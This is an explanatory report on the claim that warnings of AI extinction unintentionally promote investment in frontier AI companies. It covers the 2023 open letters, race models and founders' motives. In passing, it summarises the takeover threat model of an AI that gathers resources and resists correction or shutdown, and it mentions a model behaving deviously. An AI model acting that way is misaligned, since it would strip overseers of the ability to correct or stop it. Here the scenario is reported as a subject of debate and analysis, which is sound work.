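# Existential-risk warnings as unintended promotion of AI investment

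## What the claim says and where it came from

The heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, along with many leading AI researchers, have said publicly that the technology could end human life. Investors have continued to put growing amounts of money into those companies. Some critics see no contradiction in this. They argue that anyone who warns of extinction from AI is also advertising it, because a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and people will pay for a powerful machine. The usual label for such a warning is "criti-hype", a blend of "criticism" and "hype".

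OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. That was the largest single funding round ever for a private technology start-up, according to Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. By October 2026, both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were aiming for a trillion-dollar stock market launch, as the communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) noted in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of the *frontier companies*, the firms that build the most capable AI models.

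Philosophers use "existential risk" to mean more than extinction. Toby Ord, for example, also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. In the debate over AI, most people mean extinction, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping to that meaning. In this report, an *existential-risk warning* (a "warning" for short) is a public statement that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

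Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways people fear this could happen. Someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as by designing a pathogen deadlier than any in nature. Or an AI system might pursue goals that clash with human interests. The argument for the second is roughly that designers cannot state exactly what they want from a system, that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and gather resources, and that a system that could improve its own abilities might soon surpass the people trying to correct it or switch it off.

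That scenario usually presupposes *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The definition is disputed. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits, and quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, which called AGI "purely a marketing term". The dispute matters because investors are funding what the warnings are about. OpenAI said it was raising its $40 billion to pay for AGI research.

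### A word coined for other fears

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay titled "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". The essay was not about human extinction; its main targets were Shoshana Zuboff, the theorist of "surveillance capitalism", and *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media. Vinsel objected that these critics had believed technology companies' claims about their power to steer people's behaviour, and had merely turned those claims into accusations.

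Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) quotes Vinsel's definition of criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The definition makes two charges. The first is that critics take their premises from the company's promotional material, which a reader can check by comparing the two texts. The second is that the criticism then adds to the hype. Only this second charge is a claim about cause and effect, and establishing it requires evidence about an audience and what that audience did with its money or careers.

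The complaint is older than the word. In 2019 the historian David Brock wrote of "wishful worries", or "problems that it would be nice to have", in a passage quoted in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). He contrasted them with the real agonies of the present. Vinsel similarly complained, in a 2024 piece that the National Education Policy Center summarises in *Start Where the Pain Is*, that scholars who deplore the harms of technology prefer to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use and which isn't yet hurting anyone. So Vinsel was worried mainly about what critics choose to study. Other writers have since stretched the word to cover a claim about investment.

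### From the pause letter to the autumn of 2026

The term "criti-hype" was already circulating among AI researchers when the major public warnings appeared. On 15 February 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay on Twitter. He described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and mirrors the hype of the technology's advocates (LeCun, 2023).

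Five weeks later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. They asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation. They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs. The letter does not use the word "extinction", and it ends hopefully, with a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the benefits of systems it already has.

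Some of the sharpest replies came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had co-written a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), which the letter listed first among its supporting research. Gebru protested that the signatories "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper", and Bender called the letter "just dripping with AI hype", as NDTV reported. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors responded formally. They agreed with some of the proposed measures but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a phrase that PC Gamer quoted in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The term "criti-hype" also appeared within the week, in a blog post of 29 March 2023 titled "PR as open letter", which Bristow and colleagues cite as an example of the term's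 use against people who worry about extinction. Vinsel later used it this way too, as a guest on a podcast episode that Vice titled *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

The Center for AI Safety published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk* at the end of May 2023. Its single sentence of 22 words states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by the time Popular Science covered it in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

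The difference between the two texts bears on any charge of marketing. The March letter contained a burdensome demand, and executives of the major AI companies did not support it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The May sentence contained the word "extinction" but no particular demand, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. A skeptic could object that the executives signed the version that required nothing of them. But many other signatories had no AI product to sell, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the Stanford emeritus professor Martin Hellman. Elon Musk fits neither pattern, since he signed the March letter and was then reported to be backing his own ChatGPT competitor.

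The argument resurfaced in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning of extinction. Serazio's article for *Fortune* opens with a new model behaving deviously and experts calling for a moratorium, which sounds like that month's news until he reveals that he is describing March 2023. He observes that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI between the two alarms.

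### Four claims that critics run together

People who call extinction warnings "hype" may mean any of four things, and they often mean several at once.

People who make this claim may mean that the warnings are false, as Seymour thinks. He argues that a language model has no goals of its own "any more than a thermostat" does, and that the story of a machine scheming to survive depends on confusing regularities that researchers observe in its output with aims that could actually drive it.

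People who make this claim may mean that the warnings are *insincere*, a sales technique that the speakers don't believe. Brian Merchant, the *Los Angeles Times* technology columnist, came close to this in March 2023 when he wrote that for someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". But Merchant's remark is about whose interests the talk serves, and a person can sincerely believe something convenient. Evidence on sincerity comes mostly from *costly signals*, acts such as giving up a job, which are credible because they demand more sacrifice than an insincere person would accept. Signing a one-sentence statement demands too little to count.

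Or they may mean that the warnings *distract* from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and worker exploitation. This was the main point of most criticism in 2023, and because it is a claim about attention, experiments on readers can test it. The organisers of the May statement did not accept that the two concerns compete. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling with "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" while also confronting the risk to human existence.

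Finally, they may mean that the warnings *promote* AI, whatever the speaker intended. On this reading, some of the founders, staff, capital or state support now going into AI would not have gone there without the warnings. Such an increase is a *promotion effect*.

The promotion claim can hold when the other three fail. Seymour writes that fear of AI was part of the justification for starting OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently acquired. Even if that fear was reasonable and sincere, and drew no readers or grants away from people who studied biased algorithms, the warnings led to one more organisation trying to build AGI if the founders would not have started the company without them. The other three claims can also hold when the promotion claim fails, because a mistaken and dishonest warning that pushes every other AI story off the front page might frighten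 investors away.

Academic work has not always separated the claim that existential-risk warnings increase investment in AI from the claim that they distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles, editorials and blog posts, and the first effect they list is "increased hype and investment in AI". They then sensibly ask why more investment should mean less attention to present harms, since the money could pay for work on both those harms and existential risk. Investment could therefore rise without drawing attention away from present harms, but this leaves open whether the warnings raised investment.

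### Who holds which version

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, puts the most weight on intent. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) starts with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research into whether smoking was harmful. He argues that AI executives found a better trick, which is to talk up future catastrophe so that present harms look small and only the makers seem able to control the product. He points out that the lists of AI risks published by the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not include the collapse of society. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the words of the May statement. She praised the industry's voluntary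 rules in the same speech and, he writes, pushed a few months later to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril's argument is more about regulation than investment, and it relies on the order of events. It is weak where it treats the March letter as an early move in the industry's strategy. He remarks that none of the executives who signed the letter kept to the pause, but the big companies' executives had not signed it. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it than that they followed a secret plan.

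Seymour's and Serazio's versions of the claim do not require a plan. Seymour says he does not doubt the good faith of people like Coxon. In his view, a sincere belief that AI could cause extinction becomes a reason to found and fund AI companies, because believers reason that if conscientious people do not develop the technology, worse people will. He also thinks the belief is false and a distraction. Serazio leaves open whether it is true. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. A machine that could do that, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". In his account, the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", even if the risks are real.

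Serazio states the promotion claim most clearly, and he supports it with an argument about what a buyer would find impressive. His own research slightly complicates the claim. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so companies use at least some of their advertising to reassure people. The commercials do not refute him, because consumer advertisements are a poor guide to what persuades someone with a billion dollars to invest.

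Bristow and colleagues give the fullest list of ways that talk of existential risk could benefit businesses. It makes a company's product sound sophisticated, helps executives get a hearing with regulators, and may lead to regulation that small competitors cannot afford. It also helps with recruitment by making the work sound important, and encourages investment by supporting the view that AI will be extremely powerful. News organisations benefit too, because stories about doom attract readers. Bristow and colleagues conclude that well-meaning academics and campaigners "can be unintentionally promoting corporate interests" when they speak of extinction. They wrote the paper to calm a quarrel between two camps of AI researchers and take no side on whether the risk is real, so it is useful evidence of how widely people hold the promotion claim. It is weaker evidence that the claim is true.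 They cite a *Nature* editorial of June 2023 for the effect on investment, and for the unintended promotion they cite a source whose details they withhold because of "the sensitivity of the topic".

Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theory of why the effect might last. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints. What he calls "deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future, so nobody can check them now, and money and attention keep flowing in the meantime. Fear sustains this hype as much as hope does, because threats of extinction attract attention, make the people who issue them seem ethically serious, and create new business. His best example is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers a digital identity system for a world full of AI. Altman is therefore both developing the technology said to be dangerous and selling a remedy.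 The paper is theoretical, drawing on public statements by AGI's promoters, and does not measure how investors responded to them. It also misdates the pause letter, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, when it came out almost two months before. The order matters because the paper describes how one statement set off the next.

Not everyone who calls the warnings hype thinks they help the industry. In *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed three harms of such talk: it distracts from real risks, it is "another form of hype" because it leads people to overestimate what AI can do, and it could slow down very beneficial progress in AI. People who overestimate AI may buy it, but they may also try to ban it. Ng's third harm contradicts the promotion claim. It describes a *deterrent effect*, meaning any decrease the warnings cause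 in the founders, staff, capital or state support for AI, or any restraint they add on building it.

### What would count as evidence

Swoboda and colleagues address the causal claim more directly than most. They accept that investment rose alongside the warnings. The 2024 AI Index, an annual statistical survey, reported that funding for generative AI had nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they write that there is "no evidence" that talk of existential risk caused any of this increase, and they propose a simpler explanation: ChatGPT impressed people, which attracted investment, and the resulting rush of development made more people worry about extinction. On this view, the investment helped to cause the alarm, and the two would rise together even if the alarm attracted no investment. They add that some warnings, such as the warning that existing models could help someone make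 a biological weapon, do not flatter the technology much because they do not depict an all-powerful machine.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not disinterested. Its objection is still good, and Serazio's figure of hundreds of billions between 2023 and 2026 does not refute it. But the alternative explanation has no more data behind it than the claim it replaces. ChatGPT might account for most of the growth and the warnings for some of it. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also cannot explain why anyone founded a company in 2015.

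Choosing between these accounts requires asking about the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the warning. The promotion effect is any support AI received beyond what it would have received in that case. Its size depends on which warnings are imagined away. If only the one-sentence statement of May 2023 is removed, the effect may be tiny, since ChatGPT was already famous and the companies were already rich. But the list of companies might be different if philosophers and technologists had written nothing about dangerous AI before 2015.

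Nobody can observe a world without the warnings, so the evidence has to come from cases where a warning plausibly made the difference. A founder's private letter from the time, giving the danger as the reason to start a company, would be strong evidence, and a speech giving the same reason ten years later would be weaker. It would also be evidence if people who had just read a warning became more willing to invest than similar people who had not, or if an official record showed that a government funded AI because of extinction warnings. A rise in investment after each open letter would be very weak evidence, because ChatGPT and its successors could have caused the same rise. A law that a warning helped to pass, or an engineer who heard one and left the field, counts toward the deterrent effect. The *net effect* is the promotion effect minus the deterrent effect, and it can be negative.

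## How a warning could raise or lower investment

The same warning reaches investors, founders, engineers, officials and voters, who can draw opposite lessons from it. An investor may decide that AI is more powerful than it looked, while an official may decide that it needs a licence. A warning could bring money or people into AI in at least five ways and keep them out in at least four, and each of these would leave different evidence.

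### Routes to promotion

Most simply, a warning could raise investment because people take danger as a sign of power, as Serazio describes. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing". He thought most signatories of that May's one-sentence statement were genuinely worried, but he expected businesses to conclude that they would fall behind without AI. Popular Science quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thought the signatories were in effect shouting "hold me back!", as people do when they want onlookers to imagine how the fight would go.

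Danger should impress venture capitalists more than most people because, as Belsunces Gonçalves points out, they treat volatility as an advantage. A fund that expects most of its companies to fail needs a few enormous successes, and it can lose no more money than it invested in a company, even if that company causes an existential catastrophe. But a warning can only have this effect if the investor learns something from it. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for a month already has better evidence of what it can do. If warnings do raise investment this way, people who read one should raise their estimate of AI's abilities and become keener to invest as a result, with the largest change among those who knew least.

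Founders and governments may reason instead that if somebody is going to build a dangerous machine, better us than them. They must also believe that a rival will build it anyway and will be less careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expresses this reasoning as a formula. The extra value of building the machine first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the loss from a catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference between the chance that your own system would be safe and the chance that your rival's would. A founder who gives their own company a 60% chance of building AGI safely, and the rival 50%, gains a tenth of D by winning, on top of any profit. The premium grows with D, so among people who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who fear the largest loss have the most reason to build.

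People frightened by a warning may start AI projects against the advice of those who gave it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that they told Altman and Musk beforehand that starting OpenAI seemed foolish. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), government officials might also tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

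If "better us than them" has motivated people, their letters and memos from the time should name both the danger and a rival. Their enthusiasm should also depend on the rival, as Albert Einstein's did. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes his later remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

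A third possibility is that people buy AI to defend themselves against AI. An analyst argued in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that if criminals can use AI to break into networks, a bank has to buy AI it could otherwise have done without to keep them out. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, models investors who buy AI stocks as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. Most of them cannot invest in private AI companies, so they pay extra for shares in the publicly traded ones.

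Both versions work only if the buyer would survive the danger. Neither a share nor a bank's security product has any value if everyone dies. This route therefore fits warnings about hacking or unemployment better than warnings about extinction. If it operates, security budgets should grow after warnings that describe a particular kind of attack and change little after general statements about the fate of humanity.

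Bristow and colleagues suggest that warnings may also attract talent. A student who reads that AI will decide humanity's future may well choose to work on AI rather than in online advertising. Some of these recruits will want to make AI safe, but a safety researcher at a frontier company may also make its product more reliable and easier to sell. If warnings do attract talent, staff would likely mention them when explaining why they entered the field, and companies known for worrying about safety would likely find it easier to hire. High salaries make this harder to test, because many of the same people might have come for the money.

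The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more general mechanism, the *attention hazard*, before any of today's frontier companies except DeepMind existed. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as the extra risk that comes from drawing attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. Bostrom's example is biological attack. Someone who wants to do harm must search through many possible methods, and if a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viruses, they tell that person where to look.

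A warning about AI could draw in people who mean no harm. An ambitious programmer in 2010 could have worked on any number of technologies, and a vivid argument that one of them would transform or end the world would have helped them choose sooner, even if it contained no new technical facts. Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard covers only true information, so a false warning would not count, though it could point people in the same direction. He acknowledged that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, but he hoped that on balance they would reduce the risk. He also noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people infer that a hidden idea must be valuable.

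An idea can become widely known only once, so the attention hazard of warnings should have been greatest when few people took AGI seriously. If so, evidence about the 2023 letters could miss most of the promotion effect.

### Routes to deterrence

A warning could most obviously reduce investment by leading to regulation. *The AI technopanic and its effects*, which is hostile to such warnings, argues that extremely negative descriptions of AI can lead policymakers to adopt strict rules that discourage its development. Anyone who believes this and also believes that warnings of doom attract investment has to explain which effect is larger. If regulation is an important deterrent, there should be laws whose sponsors cite loss of control or extinction, and investors should lower their valuations of companies when those laws look likely to pass. A law that burdens only small companies would be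 ambiguous evidence, because it could send more money to the large ones.

Warnings could also make companies easier to sue. An executive who has said in public that a product might kill people will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the deaths. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls literally existential risks "obviously" uninsurable, and asks whether even a smaller disaster could leave a frontier company insolvent and so "judgment-proof", with nothing left for a court to take. Liability should therefore matter more for warnings of limited disasters. Signs that warnings were increasing liability would be insurers raising premiums or excluding AI from their policies, and company lawyers telling executives to stop warning of catastrophe.

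A warning could also lower investment by attaching a stigma to the product. Companies normally try to keep their products from being associated with death, and Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear energy industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. He offers this as proof of how novel the AI companies' strategy is. It could equally count against his argument, since the nuclear industry had decades of experience with public fear and evidently concluded that fear was bad for business.

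Stigma can also attach to the warning itself. Bostrom calls it a "signaling hazard" when a topic attracts so many cranks that able researchers and their sponsors avoid it to protect their reputations. Talk of killer machines could once have kept serious people away from AGI in this way. If stigma still deters people, we would expect universities, pension funds and customers to be turning down AI companies and giving danger as the reason.

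Finally, staff may refuse to do the work. Some engineers who believe a warning will quit, as Jacob Coxon did, and others will turn down offers or demand conditions. The same warning can therefore repel people who think nobody can make AI safe while attracting people who think they can. Counting resignations would not show which effect is larger, because that also depends on who replaces those who leave, how much more the company has to pay, and where the leavers go next. If one starts a rival company, for example, that departure counts as promoting investment.

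### A worked example

These effects can be combined for a single investor. The numbers are invented and show only how the reasoning works.

Suppose an investor thinks AI has a 10% chance of returning 50 times the stake, and otherwise expects to get half of it back. The expected value of each dollar invested is 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 0.5, or $5.45. The investor then hears a warning, decides that AI must be more powerful than it seemed, and raises the estimated chance of success to 15%. The expected value rises to 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about $7.93.

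So far the investor has ignored the content of the warning. Suppose they now accept that one in ten of the successful worlds ends in extinction and pays nothing. The chance of a payoff falls from 15% to 13.5%, and the expected value is about $7.18. This is still well above $5.45, so the investor wants to invest more even though they believe the warning.

The large payoff becomes less likely if a government might ban the technology or seize the profits. The warning lowers the expected value below the original $5.45 only if it also creates a chance of more than about 26% that the state blocks the payoff. Without any state action, the warning would put the investor off only if they thought a third of the successful worlds would end in extinction.

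The result depends heavily on the chance of success rising from 10% to 15%. An investor who already knew how powerful AI might become would learn only about the danger from the warning. Their chance of success would stay at 10%, one in ten of those successes would now pay nothing, and the expected value would fall to $4.95. But raising the chance of success to slightly above 11% would offset this loss, so a small increase in how powerful people think AI is can outweigh a frightening increase in its perceived danger.

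The calculation comes out this way because the investor can lose only the money invested. Everyone else bears the rest of the loss, including people who would not have shared the profits. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a version in which firms that release AI agents without verifying them keep the gains and spread the risk across society. The investor would die in an extinction too, but one person's money hardly changes the chance of that, and government bonds would be equally worthless afterwards. Someone choosing between AI and bonds might therefore reasonably ignore the outcomes in which humanity goes extinct.

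### Would people shut down an industry they believed was deadly?

People who reject the promotion claim usually reply that it makes no commercial sense. They argue that an executive who wanted more investment would be foolish to convince everyone that AI was likely to kill them, because people who believed that would shut the industry down. Governments already impose costs on companies to prevent discrimination or protect jobs, and they would surely impose much larger ones to prevent the end of the world.

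The reply requires people to believe the warning strongly enough to act on it, and widespread belief alone does not show that. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity". In a Pew survey in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. The industry was still operating even though a majority had expressed roughly the belief that, according to the objection, would close it.

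People can tell a pollster that something is "somewhat likely" without consequence. Many probably hear talk of extinction as corporate boasting, so they ignore the literal claim and remember that the product is powerful. The claim that warnings promote investment depends on this partial belief. In the worked example, investment becomes more attractive as long as the investor takes AI's power seriously and puts the chance that the state will block the payoff below about 26%. The critics could therefore be right about the actual public, even though the objection would hold for a fully convinced one.

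Economic theory also gives reason to doubt that stronger belief in the risk always leads to more action. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents a model in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to have a future to save for. They then have less reason to pay for preventing extinction. But this does little to support the critics, since impatience makes every long-term investment less attractive, including a stake in an AI company that may not pay out for ten years.

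The objection is strongest as a prediction. An investor can act immediately on a warning they only half believe, whereas a legislature may need years and a much firmer conviction. A warning could therefore promote AI for some time and later help to stop it. If this is right, support for bans should rise steeply among people who are nearly certain of the danger, and the promotion effect should shrink as more people become that certain.

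### What race models add

The reasoning so far has mostly considered one decision-maker at a time, but competitors also respond to each other. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this, starting with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone.

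How much safety the teams choose depends on three quantities:

- n, the number of teams;
- μ, the highest capability a team can have, which measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness;
- e, or "enmity", which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams (n = 2), full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance of disaster rises to 67% if all the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this the "curse of too much information".

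The information in their model concerns the rivals' abilities. All the teams already know that cutting safety is dangerous, so the result does not show that warnings make races worse. But a warning could change other quantities in the model, such as enmity (e), which measures how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with how bad a disaster is. A team that learns that a disaster would mean extinction may mind losing less by comparison. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example with no information, both teams choose full safety and the danger disappears. If the warning instead inspires someone to found a third team, and e stays at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

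More investment does not always increase the danger, however. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, much as adding a third team does above. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous on arrival depends on the size of the market. A warning could therefore promote investment without increasing the risk it describes.

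Some warnings contain information about capability. An executive who says that dangerous AI is two years away is also telling competitors how far along the company thinks it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the 2013 model by letting luck help decide the winner. They found that competitors cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close, but feel less pressure to do so when they discover that they are far apart. In their model, public information makes the race safer overall unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

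The effect of news about the danger itself depends on whether anyone can still stop. Tan models two players who are already racing. Each loses D in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, so D appears in the payoffs from going first and going second, and it cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse therefore does not delay deployment. Tan concludes that greater catastrophic risk does not deter the race, but his formula supports this only for the size of the catastrophe, not its probability. In the winner-takes-all case, a player deploys once the prize is worth more than the cost of deploying divided by the chance that the system is safe. If a warning halves that chance for both players, the prize has to be twice as large before either will deploy.

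*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries that can still choose caution. Suppose that being first is worth 100 points more than being second, and that a cautious country would beat a reckless one 30% of the time. Recklessness then raises a country's chance of beating a cautious rival from 50% to 70%, which is worth 20 points. If the shared harm from recklessness is below 20 points, both countries race, although both would be better off if neither did. Above 20, mutual caution becomes stable. A sufficiently alarming warning could convince both countries that the harm exceeds 20 points, but each would also have to know that the other was alarmed and be able to check what it was doing, because a country that expects its rival to race will still race.

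According to the LessWrong post, if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, agreeing to stop makes sense once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. By the same rule, investors are harder to deter than states. An investor who could gain 49 times the stake and lose only the stake would need to put the chance of doom above 98% for staying out to make sense.

These models assume that people weigh the risks they know about. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more but added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were about as reckless at 90% as at 60%, and somewhat more reckless at 10%. They were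 more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind were more reckless than those who were ahead.

The last two findings come from exploratory analyses, and a game with small stakes is very different from the decisions a frontier company faces. Still, the players were risking their own payoff, which should have made them more careful than people whose risk falls mostly on others. If founders and officials behave similarly, warnings that mention a rival should speed up development more than warnings that describe only the danger, and making the danger sound worse should do little to slow anyone who is already behind.

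## What the founders of AI companies say moved them

If warnings have led anyone to start or fund an AI company, the evidence is most likely to be in the histories of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, whose founders talked about the dangers of AI. The founders and their backers have described their motives in interviews, blog posts and emails, a few of which date from before the companies existed.

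Four questions help sort these accounts. Did the founder or investor respond to a warning, or to enthusiasm about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person)? Did the message reach the person who made the decision? Does that person say it mattered? Would that person have done the same thing without it? Nobody, including the founders, can answer the last question with certainty.

### The talk in 2000

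Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg, a machine-learning researcher, calls it the first AGI company, and the usual story about warnings and DeepMind begins with him. Around the turn of the century he worked at Webmind, an AI start-up run by Ben Goertzel. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a talk there in 2000, and Legg has credited the talk as an influence.

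Yudkowsky, who now argues against building superhuman AI, was trying to build it in 2000. According to his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he thought in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and by 2000 he thought he had proved that building one was the right thing to do. His first doubt came that year, when he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. One of the people he had in mind was Brian Atkins, who was funding the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Yudkowsky saw the problem as a small flaw in a good theory and tried to fix it.

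By the autumn of 2000, Yudkowsky was publicly discussing the patch under the name "Friendly AI". In a mailing-list message of 24 October, *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wrote that he and Goertzel had traded comments on the subject and were putting off a fuller discussion until each had read the other's designs. In *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he recalled giving a talk that autumn that "touched on Friendly AI" at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a group interested in future technologies. Around the same time, he announced in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that his own institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to others in the field.

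Legg may therefore have heard something about safety at Webmind, depending on the month of the talk, but he did not hear anyone tell him to stop. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that he kept to his plan of going ahead at full speed even after he noticed the problem of Friendly AI. He gave up the plan only in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done.

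The talk came about two years before Yudkowsky turned from promoting superintelligence to warning against building it. If the talk helped lead Legg to DeepMind, that is evidence that enthusiasm for superintelligence promoted AI, but poor evidence that warnings did.

Legg has also named as an influence *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, another AI enthusiast. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he formed his expectations about AGI in about 2001, after reading the book. He concluded from it that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would make it very valuable to find algorithms that could use them.

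### What Legg did with the warning when it came

Legg heard the warning well before he founded DeepMind. In the comments beneath *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he disagreed with Yudkowsky's plan to solve the safety problem first and build a powerful AGI only afterwards. Legg thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that followed this plan probably wouldn't be first. If somebody was going to set off a superintelligent machine, he wrote, he would prefer one that "will only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He advised maximising the safety of the first powerful AGI, because that was likely to be the one that mattered.

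The following year he proposed a kind of venture fund for AGI that would back several promising teams, drop the ones that stalled, and concentrate on safety once a team began to make serious progress. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk in London to about 50 people. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that the last of the talk's 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

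Legg's statements are the best evidence in DeepMind's history for the "better us than them" reasoning. They mention both the danger and the competition, and he made them before he had a company to promote. They also show that the warning didn't deter him, though he fully understood it. He had already been working towards AGI for years, so they don't show that the danger made him want to build it. The warning seems to have given him a reason to be early and careful about something he already meant to do.

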